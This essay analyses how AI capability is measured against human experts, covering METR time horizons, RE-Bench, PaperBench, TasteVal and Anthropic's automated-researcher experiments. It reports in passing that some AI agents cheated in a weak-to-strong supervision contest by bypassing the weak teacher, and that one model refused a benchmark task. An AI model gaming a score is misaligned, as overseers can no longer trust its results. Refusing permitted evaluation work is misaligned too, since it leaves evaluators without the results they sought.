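Witkin also criticises how METR paid its baseliners. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so those who took longer earned more. METR offered two bonuses to counter this. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners had spent on the task, and the fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. On a task with a four-hour average, someone earning $50 an hour would get $100 for success and another $200 for being fastest. If they expected to be fastest, they would have little reason to spend an extra hour to earn another $50. But the objection holds for everyone else, because they would collect the $100 whenever they finished, and $50 more for each additional hour.

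When baseliners work slowly, tasks look longer and AI models look more capable. Recruiting unusually able people has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so METR has not established that a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of a typical software engineer's work.

Witkin also criticizes the tasks themselves. By his count, about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which AI models have probably seen in training. METR later recalculated horizons without the tasks it lists as public and found that most models' results changed by only 5 to 10%, though it lists a smaller share of HCAST as public than Witkin does. Witkin would also have used results on the messier half of the tasks as the headline, since no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of them. Kwa and colleagues reply that progress was just as fast on messy tasks. Among tasks that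 take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and less messy halves.

Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Defenders of METR answer that time horizons on other benchmarks follow a similar pattern. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin argues that those benchmarks share METR's faults. Many of their human times are annotators' guesses, their tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. He is right that agreement between tests with the same weaknesses is poor evidence. To make a better case for the trend, its defenders have to show that it holds even when the human times are wrong.

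### Levels and trends

An error that changes all human times by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged, so each dispute can be expressed as a number of months of AI progress. The table below does this using a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for models released since 2023.

| Different choice | Effect on horizons | Equivalent in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Use ordinary averages instead of geometric means | About 25% longer | 1.4 months |
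| Count failed attempts | 28 to 47% longer | 1.5 to 2.4 months |
| Time people who are all slower, or all faster, by the usual spread between people | Longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 | 5 months |
| Time maintainers instead of newcomers, if every task were like the software repairs | 5 to 18 times shorter | 10 to 18 months |

ErnestScribbler's estimate, a factor of 2.3, is a reasonable guide to how far off a sample like METR's could be. Even the extreme case in the last row would delay any given horizon by at most a year and a half. Such a delay matters more to someone deciding whether to hand work to an AI agent this month than to a forecaster looking several years ahead.

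ErnestScribbler changed the human times in several ways, allowing for failed attempts, for tasks with few attempts and for those where METR had only an estimate. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. METR had found much the same when it added random errors to its human times, and its explanation is that the tasks span such a wide range. With the longest about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, an error of two or three times in either direction hardly tilts the line. (A well-measured past does not settle the future. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to the same results about equally well, and they soon diverge.)

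METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If that amount differs between short and long tasks, the growth rate is less certain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between the logarithm of human time and AI difficulty with a flexible curve, the same for all the models, and fitted its shape to the data.

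The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat range, knowing that one task takes people 5 minutes and another 25 barely helps predict which one an AI model will fail. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested the two approaches on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and theirs predicted success better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of GPT-4's generation. The two approaches gave nearly the same curves for the strongest models.

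The analysis did not examine why the flat stretch exists, and it assumed that METR had measured human times well. Part of the reason may be the time baseliners spent on instructions and submission, which often made up much of the total on short tasks. This could give two tasks of very different difficulty similar times.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model from its successes and failures, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart seems to be a good record of the models' capability, even where its units are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the relationship will stay straight for tasks longer than METR's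 current ones, and another flat or steep stretch could begin just beyond those.

If METR's stronger baseliners tended to do the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models' time horizons depend on the long tasks, so METR would be underestimating both how capable those models are and how fast AI is progressing.

There are good reasons to suspect that the baseline times for harder tasks come from more able people. METR matches people to tasks according to what they know, and its bonuses encourage people to leave tasks they might fail. Counting only successes adds to the effect, because nearly everyone succeeds at an easy task but the average time for a hard one reflects only the minority who could do it. Kwa and colleagues recognise that counting only successes may have led them to underestimate the pace of progress.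 ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts deals with some of this problem, but it can't show whether the people who attempted the hard tasks were already more able.

This affects the estimated doubling time more over periods with fewer doublings. Suppose the recorded times for the longest tasks are half what a typical baseliner would need and those for the shortest are correct. Correcting the error would add one doubling to the growth in horizons. From GPT-2 (two seconds) to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), horizons doubled about 13 times, so the correction would shorten the doubling time by about 7%. From the GPT-4 of November 2023, they doubled only about six and a half times, so it would shorten the doubling time by 13%. If the whole error fell within a period in which horizons only quadrupled, the correction would shorten the doubling time by a third.

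Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software. Its time labels assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took far longer than the labels on the easiest repairs but about as long as expected on two harder ones. Using the labels, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half of what they got from METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They think the labels' uneven accuracy may explain the difference.

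The choice of baseliners could most distort claims that progress sped up in 2025, because those claims depend on a short period and on METR's longest tasks. METR reported in January that most of those tasks have estimated human times instead of measured ones. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has similarly pointed out that if the estimates are consistently too long or too short, METR could be misjudging the acceleration. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether more skilled baseliners did the harder tasks.

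## Contests between AI agents and expert researchers on equal budgets

Many of these problems disappear when experts and AI agents work on the same open-ended problem for eight hours and each get a score. Nobody has to finish, so there are no failed attempts to exclude and no human completion times to estimate. Equal-budget comparisons raise different questions, mainly what the evaluator should limit and, when only two or three people attempt each task, whose score should represent expert performance.

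### How a contest works

Each task comes with a working starting solution that leaves plenty of room for improvement, and a program that scores any new solution on a continuous scale. A shared limit can still favour one side. AI agents do well under a time limit of a few hours because they can write a program in seconds. A limit on computing favours whoever chooses experiments carefully, and it gives people time to think.

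The raw scores come in different units, such as milliseconds for one task and prediction error for another, so evaluators rescale them before averaging:

s = (y − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀)

Here y is the raw score, y₀ is the starting solution's score and y₁ is the score of a strong reference solution. Suppose the task is to train a small language model to the lowest possible prediction error. The starting solution has an error of 4.0, the reference solution has 3.0, and a contestant gets 3.4. The rescaled score is (3.4 − 4.0) / (3.0 − 4.0), or 0.6, so the contestant closed 60% of the gap. A contestant that beats the reference solution gets a rescaled score above 1.

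These scores depend on how good the reference solution is. With a weaker reference solution of 3.5, the same contestant would have scored 1.2. So an AI agent with twice the experts' average score has not done work that is twice as good in any general sense. Tasks with weak reference solutions also count for more in the average.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven problems. In one, contestants speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. In another, they repair a model with scrambled word representations. In a third, they use small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run.

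METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people. It found them through its staff's professional networks, among applicants for its own research jobs and in doctoral programmes in machine learning. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. METR then compared people with the best AI agents of the time at three budgets:

| Total budget per problem | What the human score represents | Result |
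|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | An attempt after its first two hours | AI agents scored about four times as high |
| 8 hours | One complete attempt | People were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The best of four eight-hour attempts | People scored about twice as high |

METR split each AI agent's budget into many short runs and kept the best one, because the agents of 2024 tended to get stuck when left running. A budget of 32 hours allows 64 runs of half an hour or 16 runs of two hours. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding a very good solution in a half-hour run. The chance that at least one run succeeds is then 34% with 4 runs, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. Adding more half-hour runs only helps with solutions that an agent can find in half an hour, which is why the agents gained less and less from larger budgets.

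RE-Bench's human score for a 32-hour budget is the best result from four eight-hour attempts, usually by four different people. One person working for four eight-hour days might have done better, because they would have kept everything they learned on the first day, or worse, if they had spent all four days on a bad idea. RE-Bench shows that people kept improving up to the eighth hour while AI agents slowed down. Beyond that point, it shows only the benefit of hiring more people and keeping the best result, though commentators often cite it as evidence that people pull ahead on long projects.

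The models in that comparison were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. On four of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 has since matched the average result of METR's experts after eight hours of work in most of its attempts.

### PaperBench

In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), people worked on a single task for days. AI agents had to reproduce the experiments in 20 published machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. A submission's score is the weighted share of requirements it meets, from a list drawn up with one of the paper's authors. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements in total. Contestants never see the list, so they can't check their score as they go, unlike in most of RE-Bench. Grading one submission by hand took an expert tens of hours, so a language model did most of the grading. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human graders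 (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. These participants attempted only four of the 20 papers, with three attempts at each, and worked on the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time over four weeks, but after the first week Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts at each paper, and only the person with the best one continued. Participants recorded their hours on timesheets. Hours when an experiment ran overnight also counted, so some of a person's 48 hours may have passed while they slept.

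OpenAI's o1 model led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. One of the four human attempts ended then. On the other three papers, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6% in a 36-hour run. This is better evidence than RE-Bench that people keep making progress over several days, because the same person did all the work on a paper. But it comes from three attempts, each already the best of three at its paper after a week.

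The result also depended on how Starace and colleagues ran the AI agent. In their standard set-up, o1 often stopped early because it treated the task as finished or hit a problem it couldn't solve. When they removed its ability to stop and told it to work piece by piece, its average score across all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. They used this second set-up for the comparison with people. The human lead would probably have looked much larger with the standard one.

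### TasteVal's design

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, who co-wrote PaperBench, published TasteVal in October 2026. TasteVal is meant to measure only the judgement involved in designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. RE-Bench and PaperBench test programming and research judgement together, so a contestant with excellent ideas can lose by writing slow or faulty code. TasteVal doesn't test whether a contestant can pick a problem worth solving, which many researchers would consider the most important part of research taste.

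In TasteVal, contestants describe experiments in words instead of writing code. An AI programmer, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The programmer isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description, and it is instructed not to offer advice or interpret the results. A second AI system rejects descriptions that are too vague to carry out or that dictate the code, and a third checks the reports for advice and leaked test scores. Contestants can watch an experiment's progress, cancel it, and ask another AI system what the programmer is doing. All 24 human contestants asked such questions, typically 28 each. Models asked them in about 69% of runs, typically four in each of those runs.

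Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they published a task they had decided not to use. In it, the contestant gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them, in any order, to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text, with each language counting equally. There are only 12 million tokens of Zulu, far less than an equal share, so the contestant has to decide how many times to repeat them. Much of the text is menus, spam and cookie notices, and the contestant also has to decide what to remove.

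Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time. The computing limit counts only the time when the graphics processor is busy, so reading and thinking use only elapsed time. Contestants can run only one experiment at a time. The median person worked for 67 hours and the median model run took 48. No person reached the 120-hour limit, and only 1.3% of model runs did.

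The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task. Before starting, each expert was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. METR's baseliners had no such preparation. The reading should reduce the disadvantage of being new to a project, though not as much as months of familiarity would.

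### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the amount of computing the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the amount the model needed to reach it. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert reaches a score after 40 hours of computing and the model reaches it after 20 hours on the same hardware, so the multiplier is 2x.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. The weaker side's time is the full 40 hours, and the stronger side's time is the hours it took to first reach that score. If the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10 / 40, or 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the multiplier for each of a model's six runs per task and take the geometric mean, first over the runs and then over the tasks.

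Improvement beyond the expert's final score doesn't change a model's multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human terms, using other models that they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. They obtained the 2.3x for Claude Opus 5.5 this way. The conversion assumes that the gap between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score level, and such gaps varied up to ninefold between tasks.

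The table shows the results for several models, along with a simpler measure that rescales the final score so that a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert on each task gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
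| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' level. It beat the experts clearly on efficiency but only modestly on the final result, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. It refused to do one of the eight tasks. Its multiplier on the other seven was 2.25, with the experts scored on the same seven. The intervals are wide mainly because multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude, and eight tasks are too few to average out these differences.

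In RE-Bench and PaperBench, people caught up with the AI agents as the budget grew, but TasteVal shows no sign of this. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended sooner, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every budget from 10 to 40 hours of computing. They also found no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models with a larger budget. Newer models make better use of the later hours. After the 30th hour of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

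### How the experts and the models worked

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5. They usually changed one thing at a time. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are still worse than experts at judging whether a result is significant.

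Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the competing models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the human submissions either, 72% of which combined published components and 20% of which only tuned a known recipe. TasteVal therefore compares people and models at choosing and adapting known methods, which is a large part of everyday AI research but probably not the part that produces breakthroughs.

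The working arrangements may have held the experts back. Researchers normally write their own code or work with someone they can talk to freely. TasteVal's checking system rejected more than five of the average expert's descriptions, three quarters of them for being too vague, while Opus 5.5 had about one rejection in every two runs. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, so they were still learning how to write these descriptions. Rejections didn't use any of the computing budget, but they took time and patience.

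Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether working through the AI programmer had lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.8 scored practically the same either way, with 0.84x through the AI programmer and 0.80x when it wrote its own code. They did not run this test with people, so an expert who wrote their own code might have done better or worse than the baseline.

A more serious limitation is that TasteVal's tasks give very clear feedback. Contestants can see a reliable score after every submission, usually within ten minutes, whereas working researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rules, the scores and the data used to calculate them. On these versions, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

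With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. For Opus 5.0, the interval runs from a loss of four fifths to a slight gain. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because their results came from the normal versions, in which they could see their scores. Experts would presumably have done worse without scores too. Models probably depend a good deal on clear feedback, but this test can't show whether they depend on it more than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test Opus 5.5 on these versions.

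### Whose score counts as the expert's

TasteVal had 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task, and the best expert result on each task set the standard. If people's results follow a bell curve, the best of two people is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.85, and the best of ten 1.54. A task with two experts therefore has, on average, an easier standard than one with four.

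The full calculation raises the standard a little further. For each score, it uses the expert who reached that score with the least computing. If one expert started quickly and another finished strongly, the model is compared with a combination of the two. The model's result is an average over six runs. TasteVal therefore compares a typical run by the model with the best of a few people, which makes Opus 5.5's result more impressive than the same result would be against the experts' average.

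The published interval doesn't cover the choice of experts, though, because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the human results fixed. If they had recruited someone twice as efficient as their best expert for two of the eight tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 would have fallen by a factor of 1.19 (2^(2/8)), from 2.3 to about 1.9. If the interval had moved down with it, the lower end would have been 0.97, and Opus 5.5 would no longer have been significantly better than the experts.

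*AppSci-Bench* shows that the result can depend on which human attempt the AI agent is compared with. Over the seven tasks, the agent averaged 0.54, while the weaker of the two human attempts averaged 0.49 and the stronger 0.66. People had a flexible limit of four hours, and the agent had three hours. The agent's average includes only three successful attempts per task and no failed ones.

On one task, checking suppliers' invoices against contracts, the choice made no difference because both people scored 0.99. The agent averaged 0.72, and its scores varied widely between attempts. Even two people are enough here to show that a competent person can do the task almost perfectly every time and that the agent can't.

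### Anthropic's comparisons with its own and outside researchers

Anthropic ran two comparisons in 2026 in which the AI side had far more chances than the human side. The first, in April, was on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in which researchers train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Scores run from 0, where the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

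In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents could share findings and submit any number of solutions for scoring.

The budgets were very unequal. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112. The agents also started with the researchers' code, so they were building on the researchers' week of work. The researchers had set out to get the most from existing methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can make rapid progress on a well-defined research problem, but it provides little evidence about how two experts would have done with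 the same time and freedom.

Some of the agents' progress was also specific to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result on programming. But when the researchers tried a method from the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement. Some agents cheated. In mathematics, one ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. The researchers disqualified such entries.

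For the second comparison, in August, Anthropic recruited 28 outside researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, collected 30 methods from them for training faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. The researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to write down a method and couldn't test it. Chen and colleagues then carried out each method as written.

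Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They tested about 150 methods and saw the score of each before choosing the next. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

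Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The scoring puts the human researchers at a particular disadvantage. Each fault had three to five tests, and to score above zero, a method had to improve results on all of them without noticeably damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero. An agent could see when its method had failed in this way and correct it in the next attempt, but a researcher never found out. The best of 150 noisy results will also look better than it really is.

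To give the researchers' ideas a fairer chance, Chen and colleagues also started 30 new AI runs from them, one idea per run, and let the agents improve them. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. However, all the agents had read a survey of the published research and may have found much of the researchers' expertise there. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not match the strongest researchers in the field.

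### Whether people may use AI

These comparisons had different rules about AI assistance, and the rules change what a win for the AI side means:

| Comparison | AI help allowed for people | What it means if the AI agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench and PaperBench | Any AI tools available at the time | The agent beats a professional who has the tools of 2024 or early 2025 |
| TasteVal | A shared AI programmer, but no help with designing experiments or interpreting results | The model designs and interprets experiments better than an expert does unaided |
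| *AppSci-Bench* | A programming assistant running the same model as the agent | The person adds nothing to what the model can do alone |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Help with finding papers and writing up, but not with the idea itself | The agents' tested methods beat a researcher's untested ones |

A human baseline that allows AI tools goes out of date. The people in RE-Bench could use 2024 chatbots, and they would score higher with 2026 assistants. If an evaluator compares a new model with the old human scores, some of the model's apparent lead comes from the people having older tools. TasteVal avoids this problem by banning AI tools, so its expert scores should remain usable for longer. But a ban is difficult to enforce over 67 hours of work, and it makes the human baseline less realistic, since few AI researchers now work without such tools.

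The ban also limits what we can conclude from TasteVal's main result. Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than experts who were thinking for themselves, but TasteVal didn't test whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 does better than Opus 5.5 alone. An AI company would want to know that when deciding whether it still needs those experts.

*AppSci-Bench* did make that kind of comparison, though with an older model and only two people per task. People working with Opus 4.8 averaged 0.58 over the seven tasks, slightly above the model's 0.54 on its own. The clearest difference was in finding out what the user wanted. Each task began with a vague request from a simulated business user, who gave details only when asked. The people discovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model on this measure.

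## Why week-long expert comparisons are rarely run

Few evaluators have kept experts on one problem for even as long as TasteVal's median of 67 hours, and METR's human baselines become scarce at much shorter durations. METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, six of them with human baselines. By January 2026, METR had 31 such tasks but baselines for only five.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks, whose human times are also estimates, according to Newsroom America. To measure those times, METR would have to find people willing to work on one task for weeks.

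### The price of a month's work

METR pays baseliners at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task, or four working weeks, would cost at least $8,000. A single attempt would add little to the suite. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would take 14,400 hours and cost at least $720,000. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human work in their entire original study, less than a fifth as much.

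The $720,000 estimate is based on everyone succeeding and nobody earning a bonus. People already fail more than half of their attempts at many of METR's longer tasks. If half the attempts at month-long tasks failed, and each failure used the full 160 hours, METR would need six attempts per task to get three successes, and the cost would double to $1.44 million.

If three people each took about 160 hours, METR's bonuses for success and speed would raise the cost of one task from $24,000 to $44,000. Thirty such tasks would cost $1.32 million, even if no one failed. Building the tasks, supervising the baseliners and renting computers would cost extra.

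Most skilled people also charge more than $50 an hour. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for baseliners, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. When METR compared the cost of AI agents and people in a later study, it priced expert labour at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. (METR did not recruit experts for that study. It worked out their hours from interviews and a model's estimates.)

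| Basis for the rate | Hourly rate | One 160-hour attempt | 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's minimum | $50 | $8,000 | $720,000 |
| METR's advertised rate, before bonuses | $100 | $16,000 | $1.44 million |
| Average salary in TasteVal | $119 | $19,040 | $1.71 million |
| METR's assumed price of expert labour | $150 | $24,000 | $2.16 million |

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of $9,123 on each expert's attempt, compared with $282 on each run of Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures include the cost of the graphics processor and the AI systems that carried out the experiments. At $119 an hour, $9,123 would pay for at most about 76 hours of work, which is less than two working weeks.

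Cost can explain why a nonprofit like METR has few long baselines, but it can't be the whole reason that week-long expert comparisons are rare. The 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000, but an evaluator pays for a human baseline once and can use it for many models. Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models, so the human work cost about $11,000 per model, close to the roughly $12,000 cost of the 42 runs of Opus 5.5. A month-long version would cost more, but even a few million dollars would be a small expense for a leading AI company.

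### How many attempts are enough

Even three attempts per task would leave a wide margin of error, because people's times vary so much. From repeated successful attempts at the same tasks, METR estimated that the natural logarithm of a person's time has a standard deviation of 0.78. With n successful attempts, the 95% margin on a task's typical time is a factor of:

exp(1.96 × 0.78 / √n)

For three successes, 1.96 × 0.78 / 1.73 is about 0.88, and exp(0.88) is about 2.4. Suppose three people finish a task in a geometric mean of 160 hours. The true typical time could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 387 hours, or from less than two working weeks to almost ten.

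| Successes per task | 95% margin | Range if the geometric mean is 160 hours | Pay for 30 tasks at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 4.6 | 35 to 738 hours | $240,000 |
| 3 | Factor of 2.4 | 66 to 387 hours | $720,000 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.6 | 99 to 259 hours | $2.4 million |
| 30 | Factor of 1.3 | 121 to 212 hours | $7.2 million |

These margins assume that people's times on month-long tasks vary as much as on METR's existing tasks, most of which are far shorter. If an evaluator had to estimate the variation from the same three attempts, the margin would grow from a factor of 2.4 to about 7.

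A time horizon depends on many tasks, though, and independent errors partly cancel. For $240,000, an evaluator could get one success at each of 30 tasks and estimate their average length to within a factor of about 1.3. Paying for three successes per task would only improve this to about 1.2. An evaluator who wants a time horizon should therefore usually spend extra money on more tasks instead of more attempts at the same ones. METR also considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty. This calculation assumes that different people attempt different tasks, because a slow person who attempts ten of them makes all ten look longer. Averaging over tasks also can't correct a bias that affects every task, such as counting only the people who finish.

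Errors don't cancel in this way when the question is whether an AI system beats experts at one particular project. To have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between the system and the typical expert, an evaluator would need about ten successful expert attempts at that project, or about 30 to detect a 1.5-fold difference. Both numbers assume the same variation between people and treat the AI system's own result as exact. A comparison with two or three experts can therefore show only very large differences on any single task.

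### What money does not solve

Ten suitable people may not exist, or may not be free. Lee expects METR to struggle to find experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs. METR's recruitment suggests he is right. It advertises part-time work with flexible hours and asks for at least 16 hours before the end of January. A 160-hour task would require ten times that minimum, all spent on one problem.

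People with jobs can work on such a task only slowly. PaperBench's part-time participants managed at most about 12 hours a week, and at that pace 160 hours would take about 13 weeks. Anyone who wanted to finish within a month would have to take leave or be between jobs, so a month-long baseline would probably overrepresent students, freelancers and people who have recently left a job. Jaffe and Sherburn say only that their experts had "recently worked" at leading organisations, so some may have already left.

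Employers are probably an obstacle too. A researcher at an AI company would normally need permission to do paid work for an outside evaluator, and their best ideas might be confidential. Evaluators rarely publish who turned them down, so outsiders can't tell how many experts they lose this way.

Even fewer people are suited to a given task. TasteVal had an average of three experts per problem, and PaperBench's eight participants covered only four of its 20 papers. A poor match wastes weeks on a month-long task, compared with an afternoon on a short one. Someone who learns the subject as they go may eventually finish, but their completion time will mostly reflect how long they took to learn it.

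A person can also attempt a task only once, because afterwards they know which ideas work and a second attempt would be much faster. Jaffe and Sherburn could run most models six times on each task, starting from scratch each time, and see how much the results varied by chance. With one attempt per person, an evaluator can't tell whether an expert's result reflects skill or luck. Each new attempt requires a different specialist, and there may be very few.

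Building the tasks also takes experts' time. For *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), industry experts spent more than 10,000 hours developing 95 tasks in which an AI agent has to improve a simulated business customer's software. The customer's first request is often misleading, so the agent has to find out what the customer needs. That time would have covered more than 60 attempts of 160 hours each, but people who have worked on a task can't serve as its baseliners because they already know its hidden facts.

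Yang and colleagues published scores for 13 model configurations while they were still collecting a human baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the customer's unchanged system and 1 is an expert's reference solution. The reference solution shows that a high score is possible, but not what an expert would achieve with only the customer's misleading request, so 0.56 could be below or above the normal standard of the profession.

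Keeping people on a task is also difficult. METR's reviewers saw baseliners abandon tasks of a few hours that looked well within their ability, and over a month people have many more chances to get bored, fall ill or receive a better offer. Still, half of TasteVal's experts worked for 67 hours or more, so well-paid researchers can stay with a problem for more than a working week. Keeping them on it for 160 hours would be much harder, particularly if the rules forbade AI tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that some developers refused to join a study of AI assistance, or kept certain work out of it, because they expected AI to speed that work up.

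Tasks are harder to keep secret when more people spend longer on them. If a task leaks, developers may train models on it, deliberately or not, and the expensive human baseline loses much of its value. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their experts only a rough summary of the problem before the attempt began. METR uses outside companies to run open models on its private tasks only if those companies retain no data. A baseliner could still undo that protection by pasting part of a task into an ordinary chatbot.

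METR relies heavily on trusting its task contributors. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor points out that METR lists their task as fully private but could hardly have known if the contributor had reused the task's ideas elsewhere. They say they didn't, but they are uncomfortable with how easily METR trusted them.

Finally, AI models may be able to do the task before the human experts finish it. Among models released since 2024, time horizons on METR's January suite doubled about every 89 days, about as long as the 13 weeks a part-time expert would need for a 160-hour attempt. If that expert failed and METR had to recruit another, time horizons could double again before METR had a single completion time from a human. By comparison, METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a new model on all of its tasks.

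In 2025, one of the researchers on the original study told the HCAST contributor that they wished every task had a baseline, but expected METR to adopt a different framework for judging safety before that happened. Late baselines still have some use. TasteVal's human results, for example, put models from as far back as 2023 on a common scale. But late baselines can't help a company that has to decide this month whether a new model is safe to release.

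### Paying people to build and test tasks

Evaluators can share the work by paying outsiders for both the task and its first human trial. In *Bounty*, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, including some of more than 20, along with examples of human performance. METR had in mind a professional earning about $200,000 a year, or roughly $100 an hour, which is twice its minimum rate for baseliners.

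The HCAST contributor says METR required them to recruit and manage their own playtester, a person who tries out the task before METR uses it. Both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor says they were completely honest and trusts that the playtester was too, but still finds the incentive disturbing. Nobody completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so the playtester's reported hours became the main evidence for its length. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one, which can hardly be right.

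METR could remove the incentive by paying playtesters a fixed fee and recording their screens. This would be an ordinary baseline with a participant chosen by the task's author. It would save some administration, but the author has less experience of recruiting than METR does.

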